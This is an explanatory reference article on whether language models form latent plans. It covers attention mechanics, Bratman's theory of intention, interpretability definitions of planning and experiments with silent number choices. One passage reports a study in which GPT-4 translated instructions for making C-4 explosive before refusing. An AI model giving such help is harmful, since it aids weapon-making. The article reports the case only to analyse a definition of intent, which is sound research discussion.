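# Do language models form plans in advance and revise them later?

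## Where a plan could be held in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, a program picks one, and the network runs again on the longer text. This process does not require the model to work out anything beyond the next piece. Yet language models write rhyming verse and arguments that reach a stated conclusion, and researchers disagree about how much of this depends on choices the model makes ahead of time.

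"Planning" can mean several things here. A model may make a *pre-task commitment*, settling on a strategy before it sees the task. After reading the task but before writing any reasoning, it may form a *latent plan*, a representation inside the network that doesn't appear in the text but causes a later output and shapes the words leading up to it. It may also write a plan out, for instance in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before an answer. Or it may improvise without a plan, choosing each word only when it writes that word. Which of these can happen, and when, depends on how the network is built.

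### One prompt, two generated tokens

Language models work on *tokens*, which may be whole words or smaller word pieces (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). For example, the prompt "She peeled a ripe" might split into four tokens, one for each word. The network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens of them.

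Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer as two additions to each vector. An attention block collects information from the text so far and adds it. A feedforward block then transforms the result at that one position and adds again. Write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out some rescaling, the two steps are:

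$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{FFN}^l(m_i^l)$$

Each $x_i^l$ is a *hidden state*: the vector the network computes at one position and one layer.

The attention block has several heads. At the current position $i$, each head computes a query, and it computes a key and a value for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The head compares the query with each key to get a weight $a_{i,j}$. The weights sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j} v_j$. At "ripe", a head can bring in information from "peeled", so the hidden state there can represent that the next noun is probably something with a skin.

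After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "ripe" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. This completes one *forward pass*, a single run of the network over the text so far. In this invented example, "banana" gets 40 percent, "orange" 15 percent and "yellow" 10 percent. *Sampling* then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, in this case "yellow". A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token.

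The second forward pass adds a fifth position, "yellow". The network stored the keys and values for the first four positions at every layer in a *cache*, so it computes hidden states only for the new one. The attention heads at that position read the stored entries along with the new one. "Banana" now has a probability of perhaps 90 percent, and sampling picks it.

The model may have planned "banana" before it wrote "yellow", if the hidden state at "ripe" already represented a banana and this made "yellow" more likely. Or "yellow" may have been likely simply because it is a common adjective for ripe things, and "banana" may have followed because few other yellow things get peeled. Both accounts produce the same sentence, so we can't tell from the sentence alone which is correct.

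### Three places for a strategy

The most durable place a plan could be held is the *weights*, the numbers in the network's matrices. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. A strategy in the weights is a habit. If the weights make "banana" the most likely fruit, the model will say "banana" in thousands of conversations without having chosen it in any of them. This makes experiments harder to interpret, because a habit can look like a commitment that the model formed early and kept.

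A latent plan would have to be held in the hidden states and the cache, which are specific to one text. Training could lead a model to store information there for later use, because it adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error at every position. Later positions read earlier hidden states, so an error at position 50 also changes how the network computes at position 10. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways an early state can be useful later. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something irrelevant to the present token because it will help with a future one. With *breadcrumbs*, the features that best serve the present token are also the ones later positions need. Only pre-caching resembles preparation, and it may still not count as a plan under stricter criteria.

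The third place is the text. If a model writes "I will check the small cases first", later positions can attend to that strategy, and a person can read or edit it. Writing a result down also lets later positions use it in more layers. In the equations above, attention in layer $l$ reads the outputs of layer $l-1$, so later positions can use a hidden state only in the layers above the one that produced it. In a 40-layer model, they can use a result that first appears at layer 30 only in their last ten layers. If the model writes the result down, it becomes an input token, and all 40 layers can process it.

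### What causal attention rules out

The sum in the attention formula stops at the current position. This restriction, called *causal attention*, applies at every layer, so the output at position $i$ depends only on the tokens from 1 to $i$, as Wu and colleagues state formally.

A hidden state computed before the task appears therefore cannot depend on the task. If a prompt begins "Decide now how you will solve the next problem" and then gives the problem, the hidden states over that opening sentence are the same whether algebra or a crossword clue comes next. They may hold a general policy, such as working step by step, but they cannot hold a method fitted to this problem unless the model predicted the problem from the earlier text.

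The restriction measurably lowers accuracy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, sent seven commercial models each prompt twice in a row, so that every token in the second copy could attend to the whole of the first. When the models were told not to reason in writing, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none, by a fairly lenient threshold (p < 0.1). On a task that listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33 to 97.33 percent. Gains on multiple-choice questions were larger when the answer options came before the question. Causal attention should hurt most in that order, because the network processes the options without any information about the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. When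 the models could reason step by step, the benefit nearly vanished (5 wins, 1 loss, 22 ties). The paper's explanation is that written reasoning often begins by restating the question. The tests, which date from early 2025, measured only answers, so they are indirect evidence for this account of attention.

Causal attention also means that later tokens cannot change an earlier state. Suppose the state at "ripe" represents a banana, and a user then continues the sentence with "red". The hidden states at "red" may favour "tomato", but the cached entry for "ripe" stays unchanged. The model can therefore "revise" a plan only at later positions, either by giving the old entry little attention weight or by computing a competing state that has more influence on the output. Later positions can give the old entry little weight because attention weights depend on each position's own query.

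Prompt repetition works within this limit too. *PARTREP* (2026), which proposes repeating only selected tokens, describes each repeated token as a later "echo" of the original. The echo is a new state computed with more information, and the old state remains. Leviathan and colleagues suggest deleting the first copy from the cache, but that would be an intervention from outside the model. Even a fully abandoned plan will still be readable at the position where it formed, so evidence that the model revised its plan has to come from later positions and from the output.

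### Why a silent choice must repeat

Randomness enters text generation when the model samples a token. The forward pass before that is a fixed calculation, so the same text and weights give the same hidden states. Suppose a user asks a model to think of a fruit, keep it secret and reply only "Ready", then asks which fruit it was. If the user repeats this exchange in a hundred fresh conversations with identical wording, the hidden states are the same in all of them until the model reveals the fruit. If those states contain a chosen fruit, it is the same fruit each time.

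A person playing this game can give different answers because they thought of a different fruit each time. If the model answers "banana" 60 times and "mango" 40 times, however, the difference came from sampling the answer, after the model was supposed to have chosen. Either it had not settled on a fruit, or its choice did not control what it said. This inference would not hold if the model had first sampled text that varied between runs, such as "Ready" in one and "Got one!" in another, because its silent choice could vary with that text. A hundred identical answers would be less conclusive, since a habit in the weights would give the same result. The same reasoning applies to experiments in which models must silently pick a number.

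In practice, the same prompt can produce slightly different computations, even when sampling adds no randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts in 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All the completions agreed for the first 102 tokens. They then split, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 saying "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in groups of varying size. The group's size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order affects rounding. Once the engineers made the order independent of group size, all 1,000 completions matched. Such noise might change a silent choice between nearly tied options, but it seems unlikely to explain answers spread widely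 over many fruits or numbers.

### Intentions that wait for a cue

Psychologists call remembering to do something in the future *prospective memory*, and the thing to be done a *delayed intention*. *On Modeling Intentions for Prospective Memory Performance* (Elio, 2006) gives the example of meaning to buy milk on the way home. *Prestimulus functional connectivity reflects attention orientation in a prospective memory task* (Vicentin, Cona et al., 2025) divides the process into four stages: a person forms the intention, retains it while busy with something else, retrieves it on noticing the cue, and carries it out. *The influence of negative affective states on the neurophysiological correlates* (Pupillo, Martinovic et al., 2026) adds that the person must interrupt the current activity to carry it out. Psychologists dispute whether people actively watch for the cue or whether the cue brings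 the intention back by itself. In an experiment that Elio describes, people who had to respond specially to certain target words took about 300 milliseconds longer over ordinary words than people who expected to do so only later, which suggests that watching for a cue slows people down. People can also use reminders instead of relying on memory. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) found that interruptions made participants miss more targets when they had to rely on memory, while those free to set reminders set more of them and stayed accurate. Intentions held in memory closely resemble a language model's latent plans, and reminders closely resemble its written plans, except at the retention stage. The model's cache automatically retains every earlier state for as long as the text stays in use. When a model fails to act on an instruction,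 it is therefore more likely that it never formed a usable intention, that the cue did not lead later positions back to it, or that something else had a stronger effect on the output.

### Tools for looking inside

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. They might collect the states at "ripe" from thousands of sentences and train a probe to predict a noun two tokens later. High accuracy shows that the states correlate with the noun, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it does not show that the network uses the information. Wu and colleagues warn that the probe may also learn to do the task itself. For example, it could guess "banana" from traces of "peeled" and "ripe" even if the network had not. Researchers therefore compare a probe with baselines, such as the same classifier trained on randomised labels.

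*Steering* means changing a model's hidden states and observing the effect on its output. The experimenter finds a direction in the space of hidden-state vectors that corresponds to some property, then adds or subtracts a multiple of it during a forward pass. Ferrando and colleagues review a result in which subtracting a "sentiment" direction was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. In the fruit example, one could add a "banana" direction at "ripe" and see whether "yellow" also becomes more likely. An increase would be consistent with a plan that shapes the words before the noun, but the added vector might just promote everything associated with bananas.

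In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two prompts, copy a hidden state or the output of one component from the first run into the second, and measure how the prediction changes. In the primer's example, copying one feedforward output changes the answer from "Italy" to "France". Unlike a probe, patching tests whether the activation at a particular layer and position has a causal effect on the prediction. It can still understate the importance of the replaced part, because later components sometimes compensate for the change.

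Another difficulty is that single neurons often respond to unrelated things, which *sparse features* are meant to address. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and so store them as overlapping directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both the rebuilding error and the use of many directions at once. Many of the resulting features have a recognisable meaning, so a researcher can check whether a "banana" feature is active at "ripe" and then steer or patch that feature alone. The dictionary could still miss a plan, because the rebuilding is imperfect. In work that Ferrando and colleagues cite, the error made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the states.

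## What would count as a plan or an intention inside the network

A steering experiment can show that changing the hidden state at "ripe" changes which fruit the model names. Whether the model had planned to say "banana" depends on what we mean by a plan. Philosophers have long debated what counts as a plan in people, and several research groups have recently written definitions for language models that an experiment can check. The philosophers' accounts require more than these definitions do, mainly about what happens to a plan after someone has formed it.

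### Bratman's account of intention

People use "intention" in three ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). Someone can intend to finish an article by the end of the month, type with the intention of writing its introduction, or type intentionally. The philosopher Michael Bratman starts with the first use, intentions about the future. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that people often decide what to do well before doing it, sometimes by picking between options they find equally attractive. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. In the definition the encyclopedia quotes from that book, intentions control conduct, people tend to keep them without reconsidering, and people reason from them about how to achieve what they intend.

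Bratman illustrates how these work together with an example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. His plan is partial, so he still has to decide how to get to the airport. His plans also rule out some options, because he has arranged to meet a friend that afternoon and can't take the afternoon limo. He has to choose between a cab and a bus. If he decides to take a cab at 6 p.m. and sees that it is 6 p.m., he will normally at least try to take one.

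Desires don't have to fit together in this way. Bratman can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

How strongly an intention resists reconsideration depends on what the person learns. If Bratman comes to believe that he cannot do what he intended, he has to reconsider. If he finds another reason in favour of it, he normally has no cause to. In intermediate cases, he might have decided to go to the theatre, then find on arriving that the tickets cost more than he expected, or learn that a string quartet is playing nearby. He might choose the concert if he reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans, so it may still be reasonable to go to the theatre. These intermediate cases are useful for experiments because someone who keeps to an earlier intention will act differently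 from someone who decides afresh.

Computer scientists have also defined commitment by when an agent may abandon a goal. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gives a definition in formal logic, under which an agent committed to a goal keeps it at least until it believes that it has reached the goal or never can.

*Beyond Deliberation*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a rival view called valuationism, on which people consult their values at each decision and intentions explain little. Improvisation in a language model would be similar. The abstract itself argues for a mixture, in which a person's intentions can shift in memory without any deliberation, which a model's cached states can't do.

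Bratman gives two reasons why people need intentions about the future. Deliberation takes time and attention, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate their actions with each other and with their own later actions. The first reason applies only partly to language models. A network runs through the same layers for each token whether or not it has already made a choice, although later positions can reuse a stored result instead of computing it again. Coordination seems the better reason for a model to plan, since the words it writes now have to fit the words it writes later.

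### Intention as the reason for an action

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention *with which* an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants intending them to grow if she wouldn't bother watering them when they were certain to grow anyway.

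To make this formal, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and let $\hat\pi$ be another policy it could have followed. $U$ stands for the things the agent values, $Y$ for a set of outcomes, and $W$ for the chance circumstances in which we hold those outcomes fixed. The agent intentionally caused the outcomes in $Y$ if some $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

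and no smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$ would do. The left side is the expected value of what the agent did. The right side is the expected value of the alternative when the outcomes in $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$.

Suppose Alice values growth at 5 and the act of watering at −1, so that watering gives her 4 in total. Staying indoors normally gives her 0, but it gives her 5 if growth is guaranteed. Staying indoors is then better than watering, so she intended the growth. Watering also wets the patio. If we guarantee only a wet patio, staying indoors still gives her 0, so she did not intend to wet it. $Y$ must be no larger than necessary, so we can't add the wet patio to it alongside the growth.

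An observer usually can't see what an AI system values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test of intention. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. The researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to make a user say "banana" once. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user had mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

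Another of their examples shows how the behavioural test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it. Alternatively, it may have recognised the instructions all along, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The added sentence was meant to establish only that the user already knew how to make C-4, but it may have changed other things as well.

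Even when the test works, it doesn't show that a model planned ahead. Ward and colleagues distinguish their notion from intentions for the future. GPT-4 could have produced each hint by rereading its instructions, without carrying over any choice from one message to the next. Ward and colleagues also argue that their definition captures commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy commits its future decisions. But in a language model, the policy is largely a learned disposition stored in the weights.

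### Definitions that look inside the model

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires a representation inside the model to do two things. Let $n$ be the number of input tokens and $t$ the planned token or concept.

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output $t$ at some position $n+k$, with $k>1$. The planned token therefore cannot be the very next one.
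- **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to output a context that "licenses" $t$, meaning text that $t$ fits into.

An earlier version of the paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, states explicitly that the representation must help cause both the planned word and its context. It isn't enough for one part of the network to predict the word while an unrelated part produces suitable text before it.

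Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a procedure for sparse features. Suppose the model is about to write token $y_n$, and $y_m$ is a token it will write later. A feature has *future-token encoding* if $y_m$ is among the top $K$ tokens when the researchers project the feature's direction through the network's final matrix, the one that produces token scores. To test for *precursor influence*, they subtract a multiple of that direction from the hidden state at one layer and position $t$, and let the model write again from position $t+1$. The feature passes if three things happen:

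- the next token $y_n$ changes;
- at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes;
- $y_m$ disappears from the text.

The model is planning for $y_m$ if a single feature meets both criteria, with $t<n<m$. Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation if a feature encodes the future token but affects the output only just before that token is due. They use a "can't say" category when the future token already appears in the prompt or when steering reduces the output to nonsense.

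They say the definitions depend on several assumptions, including that the final matrix can be used to tell what a feature is about. That assumption could fail. Hanna and Ameisen found that on a Spanish task, the relevant features in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models responded to the planned noun in English. If a feature that represented a plan to write *pulpo* promoted "octopus" instead, a test for *pulpo* would miss it.

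Precursor influence also places a weaker requirement on the earlier text than backward planning does. The words before the goal must change, but they need not have been setting it up. For example, if a feature represents the general topic of a paragraph, suppressing it could change every word and so remove $y_m$.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines planning more directly. In forward planning, the model forms representations at earlier positions that encode properties of later "goal tokens", and in backward planning it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. The goal can be a family of words, such as those that rhyme with "light". Planning is implicit when it happens in hidden activations and explicit when the model writes it out. It is *successful* when the representations help cause the goal tokens, and the intermediate tokens make the goal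 more likely.

To test the last requirement, they take the second line of a generated couplet, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", remove the first line and the final word, and have the model fill in the ending. If the line was leading up to its rhyme, the model should produce "trick", or another word with the same rhyme, more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes.

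This comparison alone could make it look as if the model planned the rhyme when it didn't. A first line ending in "night" may make the second line dark in mood, and dark lines may tend to end in words like "fright" even if the model chose the rhyme last. Maar and colleagues also compare second lines that follow the same first line but were steered towards different rhymes, which holds most of the topic constant. The subjects could still differ somewhat, because a vector that steers towards "-ight" words might carry associations with light and night.

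*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes two levels of evidence. A layer and position hold a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can decode the coming rhyme there substantially better than at other positions. They are a *causally active planning site* if replacing the hidden state there with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme. Ma and Rui sensibly separate the two, because the position at the end of a line may attend strongly to the rhyme word and so contain information about it even if no later computation uses that information.

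Their stricter grade doesn't test the means, since the patched model could write the same line and change only its last word. The grade's value as evidence also depends on where the patch goes. In the earliest layers, replacing the hidden state of the first line's rhyme word is almost the same as replacing the word itself, so the patch would also affect a model that looked back at that word only when the next rhyme was due. An effect from patching at the line break is better evidence of preparation, because the rhyme information must have moved there from elsewhere.

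### Three test cases

Hanna and Ameisen use short examples to separate planning from things that resemble it. In the simplest, a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has reached 4, a probe could probably predict that 8 is coming. But the model needs only the latest number and the rule of adding two. If we removed the information about 8 at that point and the model still wrote 6 and then 8, that information would not have caused the 8, and the example would not count as forward planning. It would probably not meet Ma and Rui's weaker grade either, because every position predicts the numbers after it and so none stands out.

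In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the hidden state at "Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing this representation may stop the model from naming the city. This would satisfy forward planning, with "is" at position $n+1$ and "Austin" at $n+2$. Backward planning also requires the Austin representation to cause the word "is". Hanna and Ameisen think this unlikely, because anyone can predict "is" without knowing the capital. Precursor influence fails too, because removing the representation would not change the next token. The example could still pass Ma and Rui's stricter grade if we applied it to cities, since inserting a hidden state from a sentence about California might well redirect the answer to Sacramento. The computation at "Texas" looks more like pre-caching, which is useful preparation but involves no choice of means.

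In the third case, the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model continues with "an accountant". The noun determines the article, so a representation of "accountant" that raises the probability of "an" would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Another possible explanation is that the vector for "accountant" happens to point in a similar direction to the vector for "an", and so promotes the article directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features while holding the model's other features fixed, and the effect became much weaker. Most of the effect therefore seems to pass through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an".

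Nainani and colleagues' definition requires a change in some token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, but there is no token between "an" and "accountant". Read strictly, the definition excludes this example whatever the network does. That might be a reasonable minimum length for a plan, or just an accident of the wording. Either way, researchers using different definitions could agree about what happens inside a model and still disagree about how much it plans.

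### A graded checklist

The definitions and the philosophical accounts together suggest six things to look for.

| Criterion | Evidence that would show it | Philosophical accounts | Definitions for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe or feature readout predicts the later choice better than suitable baselines | Neither requires it | Most require it in some form; it is the whole of Ma and Rui's weaker grade |
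| Causes the goal | Changing the state changes the later word or action | Bratman requires it; Ward and colleagues look at behaviour, not inner states | All require it, except Ma and Rui's weaker grade |
| Causes the means | The same change alters the text leading up to the goal, so that it suits the new goal | Bratman requires it; Ward and colleagues count necessary steps as intended | Hanna and Ameisen, and Maar and colleagues, require it; Nainani and colleagues require only that the text change |
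| Persists | The choice survives when a somewhat better option appears | Bratman requires it | None requires it |
| Formed before the task | Changing only positions before the task alters how the model does the task | Neither requires it; Bratman's future intentions need only precede the action | None requires it |
| Gives way to new evidence | The model drops the choice when it becomes unworkable | Bratman requires it; Ward and colleagues expect a change once the outcome is certain | None requires it |

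A state that is only decodable carries information about the future, but many things do that without planning. A state that also causes the goal is a stronger candidate, but the Texas example meets that condition too. A latent plan must also cause the means. The engineering definitions mostly require nothing more, which makes sense for studying a rhyme or a grammatical article, since the model no longer needs the plan a few words later.

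To count as a plan, a choice should persist but still be open to revision. If it never changes, it might be a habit or the result of an experimenter's intervention. A choice that disappears whenever a new option appears does little that improvisation wouldn't do. Because the cache keeps every earlier state, a choice persists in the relevant sense only if it still affects what the model writes.

Whether a plan was formed before the task is separate from the other criteria. A model could form a latent plan immediately after reading a question and meet every other criterion. It could also have a fixed preference from before the question that shapes its answer, and never adjust that preference to the question.

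Bratman also requires intentions to be consistent with each other, which is hard to put in the table. Nainani and colleagues describe earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" active before the model wrote a line that could end in only one of them. Both might be parts of a planning process, but if they are equally strong, they look more like options the model has not yet chosen between than like two intentions.

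### Is this enough for intention?

A state could have the right effects in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he starts shaking, but he doesn't shake intentionally. Philosophers call this *causal deviance*, and some doubt that any causal account can exclude it. A similar case in a network would be a state for "accountant" that leads to "an" only because the two words' vectors happen to be similar. Hanna and Ameisen's control deals with this case, but it can't deal with every possible kind of deviance.

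Some philosophers hold that an intention has to guide the action as it unfolds. An experimenter could test for this by forcing a model that is about to write "an accountant" to write "a" instead of "an", and seeing whether it still reaches the noun, perhaps through "a trained accountant". That result would be evidence of guidance only if suppressing the model's earlier representation of "accountant" made such detours less common. Otherwise, the model might have worked out the noun again from the prompt.

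A deeper objection is that intention involves more than control. Philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe hold that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why. Many philosophers also hold that to intend something is in some sense to want it. A network could satisfy all six criteria without this knowledge or desire. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition of intent may apply to a very broad range of systems, because it includes any system that adapts in the right way.

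Bratman himself describes intentions by their function, so these criteria are in keeping with his account. If a state controls later output, shapes the steps towards it, and holds until there is good reason to drop it, we can predict what the model will do by treating the state as a plan, whether or not the model wants anything. I think this is enough to justify the term "latent plan", but it only partly justifies "intention". Bratman's account also includes norms, such as the demand for consistency, and activation patching can't show that a network is irrational when it breaks them.

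### A test of pre-task commitment

None of the definitions above tests whether a model can commit itself before it sees the task. The following experiment is this reference's own proposal, not a published study. It uses quadratic equations, which people often solve either by factoring or with the quadratic formula. Every run begins with the same text:

"You will see a quadratic equation next. Choose factoring or the quadratic formula now, and keep to your choice. Do not name it."

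The experimenter first needs a direction that separates the two methods. To find it, they can collect hidden states from many differently worded prompts that explicitly assign one method or the other, then subtract one group's average from the other's, much as Maar and colleagues do for rhymes. They then add the resulting vector at one layer while the network processes the fixed text, and stop before the first token of the equation. After that, the intervention can affect the answer only through the altered keys and values in the cache.

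The equations come in three kinds:

- *Easy to factor*, such as $x^2-5x+6=0$, which becomes $(x-2)(x-3)=0$.
- *Awkward to factor*, such as $x^2-47x+420=0$, which becomes $(x-12)(x-35)=0$. Factoring works, but finding 12 and 35 takes some searching.
- *Impossible to factor with whole numbers*, such as $x^2-5x+5=0$, for which the formula is the safer choice.

The model writes out its solution, and a grader who doesn't know which runs were steered records which method it used. The awkward equations matter most because they correspond to Bratman's expensive theatre tickets. A model choosing afresh would often prefer the formula, while a model that had already committed to factoring should usually stick with factoring. The invented percentages below show how often the model might use factoring from start to finish.

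| | Easy | Awkward | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Steering creates a commitment to factoring | 95 | 80 | 2 |
| Steering creates a mild preference for factoring | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Steering creates a rigid push | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Steering before the task has no effect | 50 | 10 | 0 |

A strong preference could look much like a commitment in this table. Testing more levels of difficulty would help separate them. A preference should weaken gradually as factoring gets harder, whereas a commitment should stay steady, then drop fairly suddenly near the point where factoring stops working. The written solutions would also help, because they show a change of strategy when a model tries to factor $x^2-5x+5$, finds that it can't, and switches to the formula. A model that goes straight to the formula may have dropped a plan to factor without writing it down, or may never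 have had one.

The experiment needs a random vector of the same length as a control, to show whether any disturbance has the same effect. It should also test adding the original vector while the model processes the equation, to show whether the vector can influence the method at all. If it works there but not earlier, the model probably selects a method only after the equation appears, or at least doesn't carry the choice forward in a form that this vector can change. Another test should replace the equation with an unrelated question, such as one about the main factor behind a famine. If steering makes the model use the word "factor" more often there, the vector probably promotes the word rather than the method. Runs that end in nonsense should be classed as "can't say", as in Nainani and colleagues' procedure.

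Even a clear success would show only that the model can use a commitment that the experimenter planted. To test whether it forms one on its own, the experimenter can run the fixed text without steering and move each hidden state to the midpoint between the two methods along the chosen direction. If this changes how the model solves the easy equations, the original states were already influencing its choice. The experimenter should repeat this with several wordings of the opening text, because one wording might leave the model near the midpoint anyway.

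## Can a model silently choose something and keep to it?

Several research groups have asked language models to silently choose a number, object or word and then answer questions about it, as a person can. The model writes nothing about its choice, so only its hidden states could hold one. These games test whether a model can commit to a choice before it sees the questions, and unlike the quadratic-equation experiment, they don't require access to the model's internals. Because researchers see only the answers, they have to work out which answers a silent choice would produce.

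### Think of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could silently choose a number and keep to it. They used 17 models released between 2024 and April 2025, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, its reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and QwQ, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. In each conversation, the researchers asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then added a scripted reply in the model's name, saying that it had chosen one, and asked a single question, such as whether the number was 3. They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers.

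To see what the answers should look like, suppose a person plays many games with the numbers 1 to 3. She thinks of 1 in 20 percent of games, 2 in 30 percent and 3 in 50 percent. If we ask "Is it 1?" and she is honest, she answers "Yes" 20 percent of the time. For "Is it 2?" the figure is 30 percent, and for "Is it 3?" it is 50 percent. The three add up to 100 percent because she thinks of exactly one number in each game. In general, if $x$ is the chosen number and $n$ is the size of the range,

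$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{asked about } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x = i) = 1$$

The first step assumes that the player is honest and that her choice doesn't depend on which number we ask about.

The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, including o1-mini, for which the paper gives an impossible −0.005. Seven of those 11 never answered "Yes" in 2,000 conversations. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64, and only three models came close to one: Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085, and Llama 3.1 405B at 1.195.

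A total near one doesn't show that a model has chosen anything, because a model that answers "Yes" at random one time in ten will get the same total. GPT-4o's score looks like such a coincidence. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, the same version scored 2.18 with three numbers, 2.025 with nine and 0.08 with twenty. With only two numbers it scored zero, because it answered "No" to both 1 and 2.

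We can apply a stricter test to the same data. Because the conversations are identical up to the question, a model that has chosen a number and answers accordingly should always say "Yes" to that number and never to the others.

| Player | "Yes" to 7 | "Yes" to each other number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinks of 7 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Thinks of a new random number each game | 10% | 10% | 1 |
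| Thinks of nothing and says "Yes" one time in ten | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Thinks of nothing and always says "No" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 60.5% | 0% to 20% | 1.085 |

A person could produce the second row, but a language model that has seen identical text could not. GPT-4o doesn't match the first row either, since it answered "Yes" to 7 in 60.5 percent of conversations, to 6 in 20 percent and to 8 in 12.5 percent. This looks like a learned preference for 7 and its neighbours, and many of the other models also favoured 7.

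At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-4o comes much closer to passing, answering "Yes" to 7 in 89.5 percent of conversations and to 6 in 8.5 percent. But low temperatures exaggerate small preferences. A model that answers "Yes" 60 percent of the time and "No" 40 percent of the time at temperature 1 will answer "Yes" about 98 percent of the time at 0.1, whether or not it has chosen a number. The test is informative only at ordinary temperatures, or when researchers can read the probabilities directly.

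Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two newer open models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. In a comparison condition, the text told the model which option was its secret choice, and both models then gave that option about 99.9 percent of the answer probability. He also let sampling pick an option and left it in the conversation, and the models stuck to it in about 99 percent of cases. The models can therefore keep to a choice once it is in the text, but they didn't settle on one silently.

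### Longer games

A single question gives a model little chance to contradict itself, so Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to think of an object, then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with other things. They might ask whether it was heavier than an elephant or softer than a brick. A trial ended in failure when no object could fit all the answers, for example if the model had said its object was both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

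A player who has an object in mind can answer each question with one comparison, but a player without one has to check every new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials, after about 75 questions on average.

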